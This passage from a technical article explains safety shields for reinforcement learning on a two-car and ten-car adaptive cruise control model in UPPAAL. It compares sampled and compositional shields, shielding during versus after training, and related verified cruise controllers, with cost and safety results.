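In 2026, UPPAAL still presents the example among its Stratego use cases and offers the model file for download. Larsen's later talks have more general titles. In 2024, he gave an invited talk called *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Optimal Cyber Physical Systems*. His speaker page for RV 2026, a conference on runtime verification, lists a talk on "adaptive probabilistic shielding".

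A shield is a permissive safe strategy that restricts what a learning system may do, so the 2015 strategy `safe` was already a shield. Brorholt, whom Larsen supervised, describes UPPAAL Stratego's method in these terms in his master's thesis, *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (2022). *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), notes that the main weakness of the approach is that the symbolic methods behind shields, which give formal guarantees, scale less well than learning. Later work on the cruise control example has tried to overcome this by sampling the motion instead of analysing it exactly, and by giving each car in a long line its own shield.

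### A shield built from samples

The 2023 study by Brorholt and colleagues replaced the exact analysis of the two cars with simulation:

1. Divide the range of speeds and distances into equal boxes.
2. Choose evenly spaced starting points in each box. From each point, simulate one decision period for each action that Ego could take.
3. Record the boxes in which the simulations end.
4. Solve the resulting game by elimination, as in 2015, but with boxes in place of single states.

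Dividing the states into boxes makes the shield too cautious, because an action that is dangerous anywhere in a box is forbidden throughout it. The other approximation, sampling, can make the shield too permissive, because it may miss a dangerous outcome that lies between the sampled points.

With boxes whose sides were 1 (in metres or metres per second), there were about 190,000 boxes, and the computation classed even the starting state as unsafe. Halving the sides gave 1.5 million boxes and a usable shield. The computation took 13 minutes with two sample points per dimension and 36 minutes with four.

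Brorholt and colleagues tested for the second effect with a driver that chose actions at random, while the shield corrected the unsafe ones. They used a random driver because a trained one might have avoided danger by itself and hardly tested the shield. They found no unsafe runs and concluded with 99% confidence that at least 99.9995% of runs are safe.

That still allows one failure in 200,000 runs, or about one in 6,700 hours of driving if the runs lasted 120 seconds, as in the cost measurements. Front also moved randomly in these tests, whereas the 2015 proof covers a Front whose moves are chosen to cause a crash.

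In return, the sampling method works for any system that can be simulated, including systems whose equations are too hard to analyse exactly. It is also much faster than a rigorous analysis of the same boxes. For a bouncing ball that a player has to keep in the air, sampling took 19 minutes, while JuliaReach, which computes guaranteed bounds on the motion, took 41 hours.

This helps less with the two cars, because their motion is simple enough to solve exactly. Brorholt and colleagues say that researchers had carefully designed a safety strategy for this model in earlier studies, whereas their own method needs no human effort. In 2015, however, the solver found the strategy by itself, and the human effort went into the whole-number model that made this possible.

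### Shielding before or after training

A shield can be active while the system learns (pre-shielding), as in the 2015 case study, or added only after training (post-shielding). Post-shielding is useful when retraining is impractical, for example because another company supplied the trained system.

The 2023 study compared the two on the cruise control model. The post-shielded driver trained for 12,000 runs without a shield, with a penalty of 10 for safety violations. The shield then replaced its unsafe choices. Often more than one safe action was available, so Brorholt and colleagues tried several ways to choose the replacement. The cost is again the accumulated distance, here over 120 seconds:

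| Shield | Choice of replacement | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | At random | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| After training | To minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| After training | To minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| After training | By the driver's own preference | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| During training | None needed | 6,912 | n/a |

The average distance was about 58 m with the shield on during training, and 90 m for the best of the other versions. Choosing better replacements made little difference, probably because the driver had learned to follow at distances that the shield does not allow, so each correction put it in a situation where its training was of little use.

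The study also tested drivers with no shield, using penalties from 0 to 1,000 for safety violations. Across the study's five systems, small penalties generally gave the lowest costs but left violations, while larger penalties made violations rarer but did not eliminate them.

These results support the 2015 approach of ensuring safety first and learning second. They don't show that the sampled shield is as good as the 2015 one. The average distance of 58 m is much larger than the distances implied by Ashok and colleagues' costs, but the two studies used different shields, run lengths and training.

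### Shields inside UPPAAL

The 2023 study used separate code to create the shield. UPPAAL Coshy, which Brorholt and colleagues presented in 2025, builds such shields within UPPAAL. Its query is similar to the one from 2015, but starts with `acontrol` instead of `control` and specifies how to divide each variable into boxes. Coshy can then merge neighbouring boxes that allow the same actions. For the bouncing ball, this reduced 1,430,000 boxes to 2,972 regions without changing what the shield allows.

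Coshy's four benchmarks are the bouncing ball, a voltage converter, a random walk and a water tank, so the cruise control model is not included. The evidence of safety is also weaker than in 2023. None of 10,000 test runs was unsafe, but a failure rate of about 0.05% is still possible.

Coshy could miss some of Front's braking because it lets the simulator draw random events by chance, whereas the 2023 method could sample them systematically. If Front brakes with probability one third, a single simulated second misses the braking two times out of three. Repeating each simulation 20 times, the maximum in the benchmarks, reduces the chance of a miss to about 0.03%. With 1.5 million boxes, there would still be hundreds of misses, although nearby sample points would make up for many of them.

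Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) show in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* that choosing better coordinates can greatly reduce the number of boxes. For the bouncing ball, 1,300 boxes are enough when Coshy uses energy and speed as coordinates instead of height and speed. The energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, so the boxes fit the motion better.

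An obvious candidate for such a coordinate is the gap that would be left if both cars braked all the way. When Ego is the faster car, this quantity stays constant while both brake. It would also turn the curved boundary between safe and unsafe states into a flat one at 5 m.

### Ten cars in a line

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) extended the example to a line of ten cars in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, keeping the three accelerations, the speed range and the one-second decisions of the 2015 model. The environment drives the front car, and each of the other nine has its own controller. Every gap must stay above 0 m and below 200 m, so a car can no longer remain safe by staying put.

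Computing a single shield for the whole line of cars is infeasible. Even with three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped the computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. After they reduced the maximum gap to 50 m, it took 78 minutes.

If each car has its own shield, no shield can keep a middle car safe whatever the others do, because the car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it. In this model, a collision brings both cars to a standstill, and a stationary car cannot guarantee the gap to the car ahead.

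The solution is to let each car assume that the car behind will not hit it. The shield of the car behind guarantees this. The rearmost car has no car behind it and doesn't need the assumption, so the argument can start there and move forward one car at a time without becoming circular. The nine controlled cars all face the same problem, so they can use the same shield, which took 6.5 seconds to compute.

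Unlike the sampled shields, this one comes with a proof for its discrete-state model. It also removes one of the conditions on the 2015 guarantee, that nothing is behind Ego. If Ego has to brake and reverse, the car behind can stay safe because its own shield allows for the car ahead reversing. This works only if every following car has a shield.

Training goes in the opposite direction, from front to back. The second car learns to follow the front car, the third then learns to follow the trained second car, and so on. Brorholt and colleagues compared this with a single shielded controller for all nine cars, and with MAPPO, a standard method for training several agents together, which they ran without a shield. The last column divides the total cost by nine cars and 100 seconds:

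| Method | Cost | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shield, random choices | 71,871 | 80 m |
| Shield, trained from front to back | 26,435 (best) | 29 m |
| MAPPO, no shield | 16,854 (best) | 19 m |

The single controller did only slightly better than random choice, probably because it had too many combinations of states and actions to learn from. The best MAPPO policy kept the cars closest together, but Brorholt and colleagues found that it did so at the risk of a crash. The 10 m difference between the two best results is therefore partly due to the safety guarantee. Many other MAPPO policies scored above 100,000, mainly because of the penalties for unsafe states.

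Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), who work outside Aalborg, use the line of cars as one of six benchmarks in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method allows circular promises, in which each agent relies on the others, and checks the whole set of promises together. This helps when two agents have to commit to each other and neither can go first. Cars in a single lane already have an order, so circular promises are probably less useful there than in the other benchmarks, such as the one in which warehouse robots must give way to each other.

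### Other verified cruise controllers

Other groups have verified cruise controllers under assumptions closer to real driving. In *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), Loos, Platzer and Nistor guided a theorem prover by hand to show that any number of cars can share a motorway without colliding. They left the limits on braking, acceleration and reaction time as symbols, so one proof covers every set of values that meets its conditions. UPPAAL has to solve the game again whenever a number changes, but its user does not have to work out a safe rule or guide a proof.

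Nilsson and colleagues came closer to the Aalborg method in *Correct-by-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016). They translated industry standards for cruise control into a logical specification, then computed controllers that satisfy it. They also tested the controllers in CarSim, a detailed vehicle simulator, to see how they would perform when the vehicle behaved less simply than in the design model. The 2015 example has been simulated only on its own equations, so those simulations cannot reveal errors in the equations.

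The controller by Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek resembles a post-shield. An ordinary controller drives for comfort, and a verified fallback takes over when necessary, including when another car cuts in. The fallback brakes gradually at first, since most dangers pass before full braking is needed. The two-car model cannot brake gradually because its only braking level is 2 m/s².

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer checked learned controllers after training instead of restricting them during it, with adaptive cruise control as one of their examples. They first proved which actions are safe, then verified that the trained network chooses only those. A network that passes this check needs no shield while driving, but one that fails has to be retrained or corrected, whereas a controller trained under a shield is safe from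 the start.

Unequal braking would be among the easier of these differences from a road vehicle to add to the two-car game, because it changes only the accelerations available to each car. Cut-ins are harder to add because the model would need a rule for how close a car may cut in, and the guarantee would then depend on other drivers obeying it.
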